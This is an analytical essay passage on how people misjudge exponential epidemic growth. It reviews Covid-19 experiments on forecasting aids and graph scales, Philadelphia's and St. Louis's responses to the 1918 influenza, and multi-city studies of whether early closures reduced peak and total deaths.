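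Schonger and Sele asked two further groups how long the country would take to reach a million cases, and how much time the measures would gain. The correct answers are 30 days without measures and 80 days with them, a gain of 50 days. The median guesses were all correct in the group given doubling times. In the group given growth rates they were 30, 90 and 60 days, which look like guesses in whole months.

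Counting in days also makes errors look smaller. A forecast of 256,000 cases instead of a million is two doublings short, which is only six days at this speed. Even in days, though, the median forecast of 15,000 was about eighteen days short, or six doublings, while the median answer from students who were given the same growth rate and answered in days had no such error. So asking about time does seem to help people think. But a hospital that has to order beds can't plan from the days gained alone, because it needs the number of patients.

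### Forecasting in steps

A person who knows the doubling time still has to apply it repeatedly. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested whether writing down the intermediate results helps. They ran three studies in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the third study, every participant read the current number of US cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first forecast the number after three, six, nine and twelve days. Working through these steps raised their final forecasts by an average of 173 percent, to 2.7 times those of the other group.

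Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this in November 2020 with 124 German students of political science. They expected a weaker bias because most of the students had recently finished school mathematics and German politicians had been warning about exponential growth for months. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March, and had to estimate the number on 9 April. Those who worked in steps gave a mean estimate 142 percent higher than the control group's, but unlike the control group, they had also been advised to double the number every three days. Jäckle and Ettensperger concede that this advice may have helped by hinting that the growth was exponential, apart from any help with the calculation.

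Jäckle and Ettensperger also found a problem in the American data. Many participants in the Lammers study gave implausibly high numbers even for the first step, and Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15 percent of them had answered carelessly or at random. Careless answers raise the average, because a guess can be too high by millions but cannot go below zero, and the higher average can be mistaken for a better understanding of growth.

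Five doublings from 50,000 make 1.6 million, which counts as correct in the German exercise but is roughly four times the actual count. Forecasting in steps helps people extend a constant growth rate, but not judge whether the rate will stay constant.

### Logarithmic axes

An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and people extend straight lines well. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers, recruited through social media, graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. They varied whether the axis was ordinary or logarithmic, and whether it ended at 1,000, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as it would if the same graph showed a country further into its epidemic. In early 2020, British cases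 looked flat when a newspaper plotted them on the same graph as Italy's, though they were growing in much the same way.

The logarithmic axis helped most with the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by an average of 31 percent a day. Estimates for it were close to correct. At 34 percent the logarithmic axis still beat the ordinary one. At 36 to 38 percent people guessed too low on both, and the logarithmic axis consistently beat only the ordinary graphs with the long range. The growth rates in these imaginary epidemics fell from 100 percent on the first day to between 22 and 29 percent on the last, to imitate real Covid-19 data. The lines on the logarithmic graphs therefore bent, so the experiment was not a pure test of how people extend exponential growth.

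Logarithmic axes can also mislead. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the American death toll up to 18 April 2020. Half saw it on an ordinary axis and half on a logarithmic one. They were asked whether deaths had increased more in the week to 6 April or in the week to 12 April. About 84 percent of those with the ordinary graph answered correctly, compared with 41 percent of those with the logarithmic graph. For an imaginary disease, where nobody could rely on the news, the figures were 92 and 10 percent. The mistake is natural, because a reader who treats height as quantity on a logarithmic axis will think the epidemic has slowed down.

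People with the logarithmic graph also did worse at predicting the death toll one week ahead, usually by guessing too high. Only 30 percent of them fell within the range that Romano and colleagues counted as accurate, compared with 41 percent of the others. This seems to contradict Hutzler and colleagues, but the American epidemic was at a different stage. Deaths rose from 39,014 on 18 April to 54,256 on 25 April, a doubling time of about two weeks, far longer than in March. Romano and colleagues also took their accurate range from a statistical model that in effect extends the recent daily increase in a straight line. The model was nearly right that week because growth had become roughly linear, and an ordinary axis suits such growth.

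In a Lithuanian experiment, a logarithmic axis made a graph harder to read but easier to predict from. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave 95 students of foreign languages or computer science a graph of imaginary daily cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. With the ordinary axis, 86 percent could read off the number of Spanish cases on a given day. With the logarithmic axis, 42 percent could, mostly because students took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to mean 500, when it means about 300. The Czech outbreak was following the Spanish one a few days later, and 96 percent of the students with the logarithmic graph saw this, compared with 60 percent of those with the ordinary graph.

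The students' numerical forecasts were poor on either axis. The correct number of Czech cases on the tenth day was 640. Students with the ordinary axis averaged about 350, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. The difference between the groups reported by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues implies an average of about 1,100 for the logarithmic axis, which is too high by a factor of 1.7. A health agency might prefer overestimates, but readers may trust it less if they learn that its graphs regularly lead people to expect too many cases.

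Plain numbers may work better than an ordinary graph. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, showed 334 people in 43 countries three weekly case counts from an unnamed country and paid them for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks. Participants who saw numbers underestimated the later counts less than those who saw a graph. Fansher and colleagues found the same with tables.

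### Warnings and training

In the first study by Lammers and colleagues, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each day from Tuesday 17 March to Saturday 21 March 2020. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they understated the growth over the period by 46 percent. They thought there had already been many cases on Tuesday and that the number had climbed steadily since, and a warning would have to correct this belief. Conservatives gave higher figures than liberals for the first three days and understated the growth more. Lammers and colleagues treat the pattern as exponential growth bias, but hazy memory would produce something similar, since a person who cannot recall each day's figure will tend to give much the same one for all of them.

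Before guessing, half of the participants in the second study read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's but still fell short of the real curve. Lammers and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which instructions had made little difference, and suggest that people were more willing to learn about a virus that threatened them and their families.

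Knowing about the bias did not protect Schonger and Sele's students from it. Schonger and Sele also cite earlier experiments in which teaching people about exponential growth reduced the bias in some cases and had almost no effect in others. The warning that worked in March 2020 contained a doubling time as well as a caution, so the doubling time may explain most of its effect.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave students a two-slide training and then asked them the same questions again. Students who had the logarithmic graph learned how its axis is divided, and students who had the ordinary graph learned to compare the size and timing of the outbreaks. The share of computer scientists who could read a value from the logarithmic graph rose from 35 to 89 percent, but the share of language students rose only from 50 to 58 percent. With the ordinary graph, the share who recognised that the Czech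 outbreak would follow the Spanish one rose from 61 to 93 percent. Before the training, the two groups of students had done about equally well.

These gains probably overstate the effect of the slides. The second set of graphs had more labels and gridlines than the first, which could have raised the scores without any training. No group answered the questions twice without seeing the slides, and everyone was retested on the same data minutes later. A stronger test would give people new data, on the original style of graph, after a week or two.

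### Does a better estimate change what people support?

After the forecasts, Lammers and colleagues asked participants about social distancing. People who had read the warning supported it more than the control group did (p = 0.019). People who had forecast in steps supported distancing and a lockdown more than those who had not (p = 0.024). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the correction had no effect, which is about one in fifty for the first result and one in forty for the second. It does not measure the size of the effect.

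The second result is better evidence that people's estimates affect their support for distancing. In the study with the warning, only one group was told that cases were doubling every three days, which is alarming even to someone who can't extrapolate from it. In the study with the steps, both groups were told this. People who worked in steps made higher forecasts and supported distancing more, and a statistical analysis linked the higher forecasts to the greater support (p = 0.011). But Lammers and colleagues randomly assigned the steps, not the forecasts, so they could not rule out that the exercise made people worry in some other way.

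Jäckle and Ettensperger asked about four German measures separately. Students who had worked in steps approved more strongly of limits on private contacts, by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. They were hardly more favourable to closing restaurants or requiring masks, and their slightly greater approval of partly online school classes could easily have been due to chance. For the contact limits, two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.037 and 0.013, but neither would pass a strict correction for testing four measures, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone can see how limiting contacts slows a virus, while the other measures either have a less obvious effect or were already widely accepted.

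Changing the graph had less influence. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. A third saw national cases on a linear axis, a third on a logarithmic axis, and a third saw no graph. The three groups equally supported the instruction to stay at home and had the same expectations about when people would return to work. More than half of respondents gave the instruction ten out of ten, which left little room for a graph to raise support, and most had probably already seen many such graphs.

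Romano and colleagues do report that people with the ordinary graph worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but supported the closures less strongly and would wear masks less often. These differences appear clearly only after a statistical adjustment for factors including how well each person had understood the graph. But the graph strongly affected understanding, so the adjustment removes part of the effect of the axis and can create differences where none existed. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups shows almost no difference in support for closures (p = 0.62) or in willingness to wear a mask (p = 0.97), and only a weak one in worry (p = 0.08). On this comparison, the American result agrees with the Canadian one.

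Banerjee and colleagues looked for a link between this bias and behaviour. For the later phase of an epidemic, their participants' median forecast for the fifth week was 18,000, while the actual count averaged 55,934. People with a larger bias reported staying at home less, having more contacts and attending more gatherings in the past week. They were also more tolerant of people who broke the rules and happier with their government's response. But they reported wearing masks more often, perhaps because people who go out need one. The bias may not have caused any of this behaviour, since a conscientious person may both forecast carefully and follow the rules. Banerjee and colleagues say that they did not design the study to show causation. They also cannot say whether the participants who saw plain numbers behaved more carefully afterwards, because the questions concerned the week before.

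### Lasting behaviour, officials and other threats

All the experiments that changed opinions measured them within minutes of the correction. None followed up a month later or observed whether participants stayed at home. Supporting a lockdown in a questionnaire takes little effort, and a small rise in support may fade as soon as the session ends, whereas social distancing in 2020 had to last for months.

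None of these experiments studied officials making decisions in their jobs. Schonger and Sele note that their students might one day hold elected office or become judges, and their results show that a good education is little protection against misjudging growth. But a minister usually receives a forecast that an epidemiologist has already calculated, and has to decide whether to believe it. Hutzler and colleagues think that politicians may ignore scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling, and that a well-chosen graph could change that feeling, but they tested neither idea. Lammers and colleagues cite President Trump as a leader who focused on the low number of early cases and seemed not to see how fast it could rise. They infer this from his public remarks, but a politician who understood the growth might say the same things to reassure voters.

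Every test of support for measures also concerned Covid-19, at a time when the disease dominated the news. If Lammers and colleagues are right that personal danger made people ready to learn, the same three sentences would help less when a threat seems remote. Participants also read that cases were already growing, and either read the growth rate or could work it out from the figures. These are the facts people most often dispute about a new threat. Doubling times, steps and logarithmic axes can help someone who accepts these facts and extrapolates badly from them, but not someone who doubts that growth has begun or has good reason to think it will soon stop.

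## What Philadelphia and St. Louis knew and did in 1918

Writers who use 1918 as a warning about delay usually compare Philadelphia with St. Louis. Philadelphia let 200,000 people gather for a parade while influenza was spreading through the city. St. Louis closed its schools and theatres within days of its first civilian cases. Newspapers printed much of what Philadelphia's officials said at the time, so readers can check whether the officials delayed because they misjudged how fast the epidemic would grow.

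### Philadelphia

Influenza reached Philadelphia on 6 September, when a ship from Boston brought infected troops to the Navy Yard, according to Stetler's *The 1918 Spanish Influenza* (2017). Nineteen sailors were ill by 11 September. By 15 September, 600 sailors and marines were ill and the naval hospital had run out of beds, according to the University of Pennsylvania's nursing school. Five doctors and 14 nurses at a civilian hospital fell ill on 17 September. *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) gives the same date for the first civilian cases.

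Wilmer Krusen, the doctor who ran Philadelphia's health department, set aside 150 beds for the Navy on 18 September. A few days later the city had about 1,200 cases, 400 of them at the Navy Yard. The Board of Health required doctors to report influenza from 21 September. For the next week the outbreak seemed to stall, and the commander of the naval district was confident that the worst had passed, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania*, a history from the University of Michigan.

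The parade on Saturday 28 September opened the Fourth Liberty Loan, a nationwide sale of bonds to pay for the war. Two days later city and state health officials met and agreed only to send out a circular on prevention and treatment. On 1 October the city recorded 635 new cases. On 3 October Pennsylvania's health commissioner ordered theatres, dance halls and saloons across the state to close at midnight, and the city's Board of Health closed schools and churches. By then 4,000 pupils had been reported sick.

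Higgins (2019), in *Homefront Casualties*, counts more than 1,100 influenza deaths in the week after the parade, roughly 3,000 in the following week and well over 4,000 in the third. Deaths doubled about every five days between the first and second weeks, then rose more slowly. The Mütter Museum's *Tackling a 1918 Flu Meme* (2020) puts the worst day on 12 October, with about 837 deaths, while Thomas Jefferson University's *Philadelphia 1918* gives 711 on 17 October. The museum's researchers went back to the death certificates and found about 17,500 deaths over six months, 14,000 of them within six weeks, according to its curator Jane Boyd in Distillations' *Spit Spreads Death* (2020). The city reopened its theatres and schools at the end of October.

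### St. Louis

Max Starkloff, the health commissioner of St. Louis, followed the news from Boston through late September. On 20 September he asked doctors to report influenza cases voluntarily, and the next day he published advice in the newspapers, including to avoid crowds. Jefferson Barracks, an army post about ten miles away, had a few dozen cases by 1 October and 500 by 4 October. The first civilian cases, seven people in one family, were discovered on 5 October, according to the Influenza Encyclopedia's *St. Louis, Missouri*.

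On 6 October, with about fifty civilian cases, Starkloff did not want to close the city and thought it was enough for the sick to isolate themselves. A day later there were more than a hundred, plus 900 at the barracks, and he called the mayor, doctors, businessmen and school officials to his office to argue for closure. Several objected, but the group eventually agreed and gave him the legal authority he lacked. Theatres and pool halls closed on 8 October and schools on 9 October. In two days around the order, local cases doubled to 1,150, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *On Oct. 5, 1918, the city health department issued this warning*.

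St. Louis lifted its restrictions in mid-November, and cases then rose again. On 27 November doctors reported more than 700 cases, the most in a day since the epidemic began, and Starkloff closed the schools a second time. Over the whole epidemic, St. Louis had 358 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) per 100,000 people, and Philadelphia had 748.

By the calendar, St. Louis closed five days after Philadelphia. It acted earlier only in relation to its own epidemic.

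### Two weeks in doublings

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch found that Philadelphia responded 16 days after its first reported civilian cases, from 17 September to 3 October, while St. Louis responded after two, from 5 to 7 October. They estimated that the difference of about 14 days equals three to five doubling times for an influenza epidemic, or one doubling every 2.8 to 4.7 days. If growth was unchecked, Philadelphia's epidemic was therefore 8 to 32 times as large when the city closed as it would have been if the city had responded as quickly as St. Louis.

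Local figures suggest the same range. Penn Nursing's *1918 Flu timeline* shows that the city's visiting nurses had 170 influenza patients in the week before the parade and 725 in the week after. That is a doubling time of a little over three days, and an epidemic growing at that pace becomes about 18 times larger in two weeks. The nurses counted only the patients they reached, so the true growth may have been faster.

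The choice of first case makes little difference to the comparison. Counting from the first reports of sick men at each city's military base, on 11 September in Philadelphia and 1 October in St. Louis, Philadelphia took 22 days to act and St. Louis took six, a gap of 16 days.

Philadelphia's weekly death rate peaked at 257 per 100,000 and St. Louis's at 31, according to a 2007 study cited in EQSTL's *Social Distancing Worked in St. Louis 100 Years Ago*. That is a ratio of about eight, rather than 18. Over the whole epidemic the ratio was only about two, because epidemics level off even when the response is late, and because St. Louis had a second rise after it reopened. Hatchett thought that St. Louis might have lost its advantage if it had waited another week or two (Medical Xpress' *Rapid response was crucial to containing the 1918 flu pandemic* (2007)). The two cities differed in many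 other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in deaths the closures caused. Other researchers have compared many more cities.

### What the officials and doctors said

In mid-September Philadelphia's health department announced that it was isolating cases and that there was "no fear of an epidemic". Before any civilian had died, Krusen promised to "confine this disease to its present limits". After the first civilian deaths he still insisted that deaths would be few and that isolation would soon bring the outbreak under control. He made a start error, misjudging whether sustained growth would begin among civilians. An official who understands exponential growth perfectly could make the same mistake, because an outbreak that isolation has contained does not grow.

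Krusen also misjudged how deadly the disease was. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Considering History* (2020), he dismissed the sickness in the army camps as "old-fashioned influenza or grip", grip being a common name for ordinary influenza. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Influenza (“Spanish Flu” Pandemic, 1918-19)* blames the disaster on officials who "drastically underestimated the flu's potency", meaning its severity. An official who expected a mild disease would have had little reason to cancel a parade, even if he expected it to spread quickly.

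Krusen's clearest remark about growth suggests he understood that the epidemic could accelerate. On 29 September, the morning after the parade, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported 118 new cases in a day and carried his warning that if people were careless "thousands of cases may develop and the epidemic may get beyond control", as PhillyVoice recounts. Krusen made the outcome depend on people's carelessness, and he seems to have thought that covering coughs and sneezes would be careful enough.

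Some of the city's doctors saw more danger and asked for the parade to be cancelled or postponed. One called the expected crowd "a ready-made inflammable mass for conflagration" (The Week's *A parade that killed thousands?*). The doctors had no mathematical model and no better count of cases than the health department, but their intuition about how a crowd affects an epidemic was enough for them to give the city the right advice before the parade.

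### Why the parade went ahead

The Philadelphia area had to raise $500 million for the loan. During the parade, bond salesmen singled out war widows in the crowd to persuade people to buy bonds, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Wartime laws punished open criticism of the war effort and anything that looked like interference with it. The Mütter Museum's staff think that cancelling the parade might have ended the mayor's career.

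Officials in St. Louis faced the same pressure. Starkloff asked for the loan drive to be cancelled, and a planning meeting for it was cancelled. But on 15 October, with more than 3,000 cases in the city, he told the police at the mayor's request not to interfere with Liberty Loan parades. He said the crowds gathered only momentarily as the parade passed. Eight days earlier he had argued for closing the city, so it is unlikely that he allowed the parades because he failed to understand the epidemic.

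Krusen probably could not have stopped the Philadelphia parade himself. According to the Influenza Encyclopedia, the legal authority belonged to the mayor, Thomas Smith, although The Week treats the decision as Krusen's. Police had arrested Smith in early September on a charge of conspiracy to murder, and Stetler describes a city hall where nobody took control. Krusen therefore needed Smith to cancel the parade, but Smith was busy with his defence and would have suffered politically for cancelling it.

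Krusen also had little data from which to project the epidemic's growth. Pennsylvania did not require doctors to report influenza until a week before the parade. The best early series, from the Navy, rose from 19 to 600 cases in four days, a doubling time of about 19 hours. Influenza symptoms take one to four days to appear, so the disease can hardly spread that fast from person to person. The jump probably came from many men being infected at once, or from doctors catching up with their records. An apparent lull followed. Even a forecaster without exponential growth bias would have struggled to estimate a growth rate from those numbers.

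On 21 September newspapers announced that Paul Lewis, a respected researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, had found the cause of influenza, a bacterium that doctors had linked to the disease since 1892. One report said the discovery gave the medical profession "absolute knowledge" for its fight. Lewis was wrong, but doctors who trusted him had reason to expect ordinary influenza.

Philadelphia's officials may also have trusted isolation because it had seemed to work in June, when a British ship, the *City of Exeter*, arrived with a severely ill crew. The authorities quarantined the ship. About a quarter of the two dozen sailors taken to hospital died, but no outbreak followed. Nobody in 1918 could tell whether isolation had stopped the virus. Higgins allows that it may have, but also that the virus may already have run through the crew or may not yet have spread easily between people.

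Newspapers also reassured the public. On 5 October the *Inquirer* told readers to put influenza out of their minds and not to discuss it. Boyd points to federal laws that censored the press to protect wartime morale. Censorship helps explain why people attended the parade and resented the closures, but it explains less about Krusen, because much of the reassurance came from him.

St. Louis had more time to learn. The first cases in Boston appeared on 27 August, and the disease reached Philadelphia about ten days later but took more than five weeks to reach civilians in St. Louis. By then, according to WashU Medicine's *'Your cold … is now a public menace'*, stories of devastation elsewhere were on front pages across the country. When Starkloff called his meeting on 7 October, Philadelphia had been closed for four days and was reporting 5,561 new cases. Philadelphia had some warning too, since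 the *Inquirer* had covered the Boston outbreak on 11 September. But when Krusen had to advise on the parade, no American city had yet gone through the whole course of the epidemic.

### Higgins's defence of Krusen

Krusen's bad reputation owes much to John Barry's popular history *The Great Influenza* (2004), which blamed him for more than 13,000 deaths and described him as a decent man who believed that most problems disappeared on their own. Higgins (2018) replies in *A Lost History* that Barry gave very little evidence of incompetence and looked only briefly at Krusen's life and career. Higgins also found that state law let the mayor dismiss the health director without cause, and he thinks Mayor Smith would almost certainly have removed Krusen for trying to cancel the parade.

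Higgins prefers the account of the earlier historian Alfred Crosby, who thought the city's response was too weak but did not blame the health department for the deaths. Crosby attributed them mainly to crowding and geography. Hundreds of thousands of war workers had moved into boarding houses and barracks, and Philadelphia was a busy port close to Boston.

The threat of dismissal is a good reason to doubt that Krusen could have stopped the parade, but a weaker reason to excuse the rest of his record. He could have supported the doctors who wanted a postponement, even if he lost his job for it. The law also does not explain why the meeting of 30 September, two days after the parade, produced only a circular.

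The Influenza Encyclopedia goes further than Higgins and holds that no official could reasonably have foreseen the acceleration, because Philadelphia had only a few dozen civilian cases on the eve of the parade. Other local figures suggest that number is too low. Higgins reports several hundred cases in the working-class districts by mid-September, and the visiting nurses alone saw 170 patients in the week of the parade. The encyclopedia is more convincing when it calls Krusen a "convenient foil" for Starkloff, who had more warning, a mayor willing to meet him, and a city in a much luckier location.

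### How much the parade changed

If the parade caused the disaster, one bad decision explains Philadelphia's deaths. But if infections were already rising fast, that decision mattered less and the longer delay in closing the city mattered more. Higgins, though sympathetic to Krusen, blames the parade for the city's unmatched acceleration in October. Boyd calls the parade "one of the triggers".

The timing suggests that the epidemic was well under way before the parade. Every bed in the city's 31 hospitals was full within about three days of it. Few people infected on that Saturday would have been sick enough for a hospital by Tuesday, so they could have filled only some of those beds. Many of the 1,100 people who died in the first week must also have been infected before the parade. The first sailor known to have died of influenza at the Navy Yard was diagnosed on 16 September and died three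 days later. Someone who caught the virus at the parade and declined as quickly would have died on 2 October at the earliest.

On 6 October Krusen announced that Philadelphia had 200,000 cases. If cases had been doubling every 2.8 to 4.7 days, the city would have had roughly 28,000 to 61,000 on the day of the parade, eight days earlier. Krusen's figure was probably little more than a guess, and the earlier total would have been smaller if the parade infected a great many people. But even if this range is several times too high, the city would still have had thousands of cases on a day when its doctors reported 118 new ones.

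A single crowded afternoon adds infections once but does not change the growth rate afterwards. If the parade doubled the number of people infected, it moved the epidemic forward by one doubling time, or three to five days. That is a serious loss, since hospitals had less time to prepare and the peak may have been higher, but it is much less than the two weeks by which Philadelphia's response lagged behind that of St. Louis. Towns all over the country opened the loan drive with parades. Pittsburgh, whose epidemic was slower and lasted seven months, ended with a higher death rate than Philadelphia.

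### What 1918 shows about intuition

Psychologists measure exponential growth bias by checking numerical forecasts. Krusen's statements before the closing order contain none, only claims about whether isolation would work, how dangerous the disease was and how careful people would be. He may also not have believed everything he said, because a health director in wartime had strong reasons to sound calm.

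The nearest thing to a wrong forecast came in October. When daily deaths passed 200, Krusen declared that the epidemic had peaked, and at 300 he called the figure the high-water mark. Deaths then more than doubled. He seems to have repeatedly expected growth to stop, much as participants in the experiments gave damped forecasts, but he may have been partly right. On 8 October The Philadelphia Inquirer (1918) reported his view that influenza was at its crest, and according to the Influenza Encyclopedia, new cases did level off at about that time and then slowly fell. Deaths lag behind cases, so he may have mistaken the peak in cases for the peak in deaths.

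Krusen made those remarks after the city had closed, so they cannot explain why it waited. Starkloff changed his mind in a day without needing to forecast the epidemic's growth. By then the count of civilian cases had doubled and 900 soldiers were sick at the barracks.

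## Did acting earlier save lives in 1918?

Comparing only Philadelphia and St. Louis cannot show whether acting earlier saved lives, because the two cities differed in many ways besides timing. In 2007 three teams of researchers compared larger groups of American cities, and economists have since studied the same epidemic with other methods.

The answer depends on whether studies compare the peak death rate or the total number of deaths. The peak is the death rate in the worst week, which determines how badly hospitals are overwhelmed. The total is the number of excess deaths over the whole autumn and winter. A measure that only spreads the same deaths over more weeks can lower the peak without changing the total.

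### The peak and the total

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch compared 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities during the autumn wave. Cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about half those of cities that acted later or not at all, according to *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) from CIDRAP News at the University of Minnesota. Closing schools, churches and theatres was more effective than other measures. Total deaths in the early cities were only about 20 percent lower, and that figure is imprecise because the study covered only 17 cities. Cities that held deaths down at first also ran a greater risk of a second wave once they relaxed restrictions, and few kept them for more than six weeks.

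Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities where they knew when the measures started and ended. They used it to estimate how much each city had reduced transmission, the rate at which infected people pass on the virus. San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City reduced it most, by up to 30 to 50 percent. Yet even the most successful cities reduced total deaths by only 10 to 30 percent.

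The simplest epidemic model, in which everyone mixes evenly and infection brings immunity, shows why the total is harder to reduce. Take a reproduction number R of 1.8, the median estimate for ordinary communities in 1918. The epidemic stops growing when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/R, or 56 percent, because each infected person then infects one other on average. But a great many people are infected at that moment, and they go on infecting others, so an unchecked epidemic overshoots. The share infected by the end, z, satisfies

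z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

which gives 73 percent. A city that timed temporary measures perfectly would finish with 44 percent infected, just enough to stop a new epidemic after it reopened. That is a saving of 39 percent, and without a vaccine no temporary closure can save more.

The peak is much easier to lower. If measures cut transmission by 30 percent, R falls from 1.8 to 1.26, and the largest number of people infected at one time falls by about four fifths. The epidemic dies down after infecting 38 percent of the city. But the other 62 percent are still susceptible, so once the measures end, each infected person infects 1.1 others (1.8 × 0.62), and cases start to rise again.

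*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, by Markel, Lipman and colleagues, is the largest of the 2007 studies. It covers 43 cities with 23 million people from 8 September 1918 to 22 February 1919, when influenza and pneumonia caused 115,340 excess deaths there, or 500 per 100,000 people. The researchers used census reports, health department records and 86 newspapers to find when each city closed its schools, banned public gatherings, or ordered isolation or quarantine. They defined a city's response time as the number of days from when its weekly death rate passed twice the normal level to its first measure, so a city that acted before its death rate reached that level has a negative response time.

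In the faster half of the cities, the median peak was 68 excess deaths per 100,000 people in a week, compared with 126 in the slower half. The median total was 451, compared with 580. The peak was 46 percent lower and the total 22 percent lower, close to what Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch had found.

Individual cities often departed from the pattern. The correlation between response time and total deaths was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that slower cities always had more deaths. Response time was therefore associated with about a seventh of the variation in the cities' rankings. Grand Rapids waited 17 days and had the lowest peak and the lowest total of all 43 cities. Pittsburgh waited 7 days, the median, and had the highest total. San Francisco, one of Bootsma and Ferguson's four most effective cities, waited 11 days and had the fifth highest total.

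Markel and colleagues also found that cities that responded sooner took longer to reach their peak, with a correlation of −0.74, the strongest in the study. But they counted the days to the peak from the first measure, so acting a week sooner automatically added a week to the count. If the count starts on the day deaths accelerated, their figures give a median of 20 days to the peak in the faster cities and between 22 and 23 in the slower ones. By this count, early action did not delay the peak, although acting before deaths accelerated may have postponed the acceleration itself.

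Their evidence from cities with two peaks is better. Many cities lifted their measures after the first peak, saw deaths rise again, and closed a second time. Denver did this and ended with 631 excess deaths per 100,000. None of the 43 cities had a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. Deaths normally fall after a peak, so the fall after a closure does little to prove that the closure worked, but the rise after reopening needs an explanation. The obvious one is that lifting the measures caused it. Another is that frightened people may have avoided each other while deaths were high and stopped doing so when deaths fell. Bootsma and Ferguson found signs of this behaviour in their 16 cities.

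### Did the fast cities have more warning?

The autumn wave spread from Boston, and people in cities further away could read about it for weeks before it reached them. In Markel and colleagues' list, 29 of the 43 cities introduced their first measure between 3 and 12 October, though their epidemics were at different stages. In nine cities, seven of them in New England, deaths accelerated before 24 September, and all of them took ten days or more to respond. In 22 cities deaths accelerated in October, and 18 of those responded within six days. A short response time therefore partly reflects the virus's late arrival.

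Late arrival could have reduced deaths in other ways. The virus may have weakened as it spread, or people who had read about Boston may have started avoiding crowds before officials told them to. Either would make quick measures look more effective than they were. The regional totals fit a weakening virus only loosely. Excess deaths per 100,000 were 555 in the East, 413 in the Midwest and South, and 529 in the West, which the wave generally reached last.

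Bias in the opposite direction can make measures look useless or even harmful, because officials closed more places, and kept them closed longer, when more people were dying. Bootsma and Ferguson conceded that "causality will never be proven" because cities nearly always introduced measures while cases were rising and lifted them after the peak.

Minneapolis and St. Paul face each other across the Mississippi, so comparing them holds geography nearly constant. Both had their first case on 21 September. Minneapolis introduced its first measure six days after deaths accelerated. St. Paul waited 35 days because its officials thought they had the disease under control. Minneapolis had 267 excess deaths per 100,000, and St. Paul had 413. This difference fits the general pattern, although St. Paul's total was below the average for the 43 cities despite the long delay. The comparison is not a clean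 test, since attendance at St. Paul's cinemas fell by nearly half while they were still open.

### Barro's instruments

In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), the economist Robert Barro tried to remove both biases in the whole sample. As a substitute for random assignment, he used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a city's deaths only by influencing the measures it took. He chose distance from Boston, on the grounds that distant cities had more time to prepare, and whether the city had a powerful elected mayor, who might find it easier to impose closures. He then estimated the effect of the measures using only the differences in cities' measures that these two factors predict.

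Barro used 45 cities and the same 24 weeks. He added up the days each kind of measure was in force, so a city that closed its schools and banned gatherings for the same 30 days counts as having 60. Distance predicted this sum fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65, and information about the mayors added little to the prediction.

Barro found that the measures had a clear effect on what he called the relative peak, the worst week's death rate divided by the average week's. The relative peak averaged 4.6, and about 47 extra days of measures (one standard deviation, a typical difference between cities) lowered it by 1.1. The same 47 days lowered total deaths by about 8 percent, but that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a simple regression, each week of delay was associated with about 42 more deaths per 100,000, but the estimate shrank and was no longer significant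 when he used instrumental variables.

If the virus weakened with distance, distant cities would have had fewer deaths even without closures, and Barro's method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the closures. Correcting for that would make the effect on total deaths even smaller. He tested two other ways distance could have affected deaths, a shorter period of observation in distant cities and immunity from the spring wave, and found no sign of either. For total deaths, the instruments also predicted the measures less reliably than statisticians usually require.

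Barro offered two explanations for a lower peak in deaths with nearly the same total. Cities may have lifted their measures too soon, since school closures and bans on gatherings each lasted an average of only 36 days. Or the measures may have delayed deaths without preventing them. To support the first explanation, he pointed to Australia, whose strict maritime quarantine kept out the autumn wave. The virus arrived in early 1919, and influenza killed 0.3 percent of Australians from 1918 to 1920, compared with 0.7 percent of New Zealanders and an average of 1.4 percent across 48 countries.

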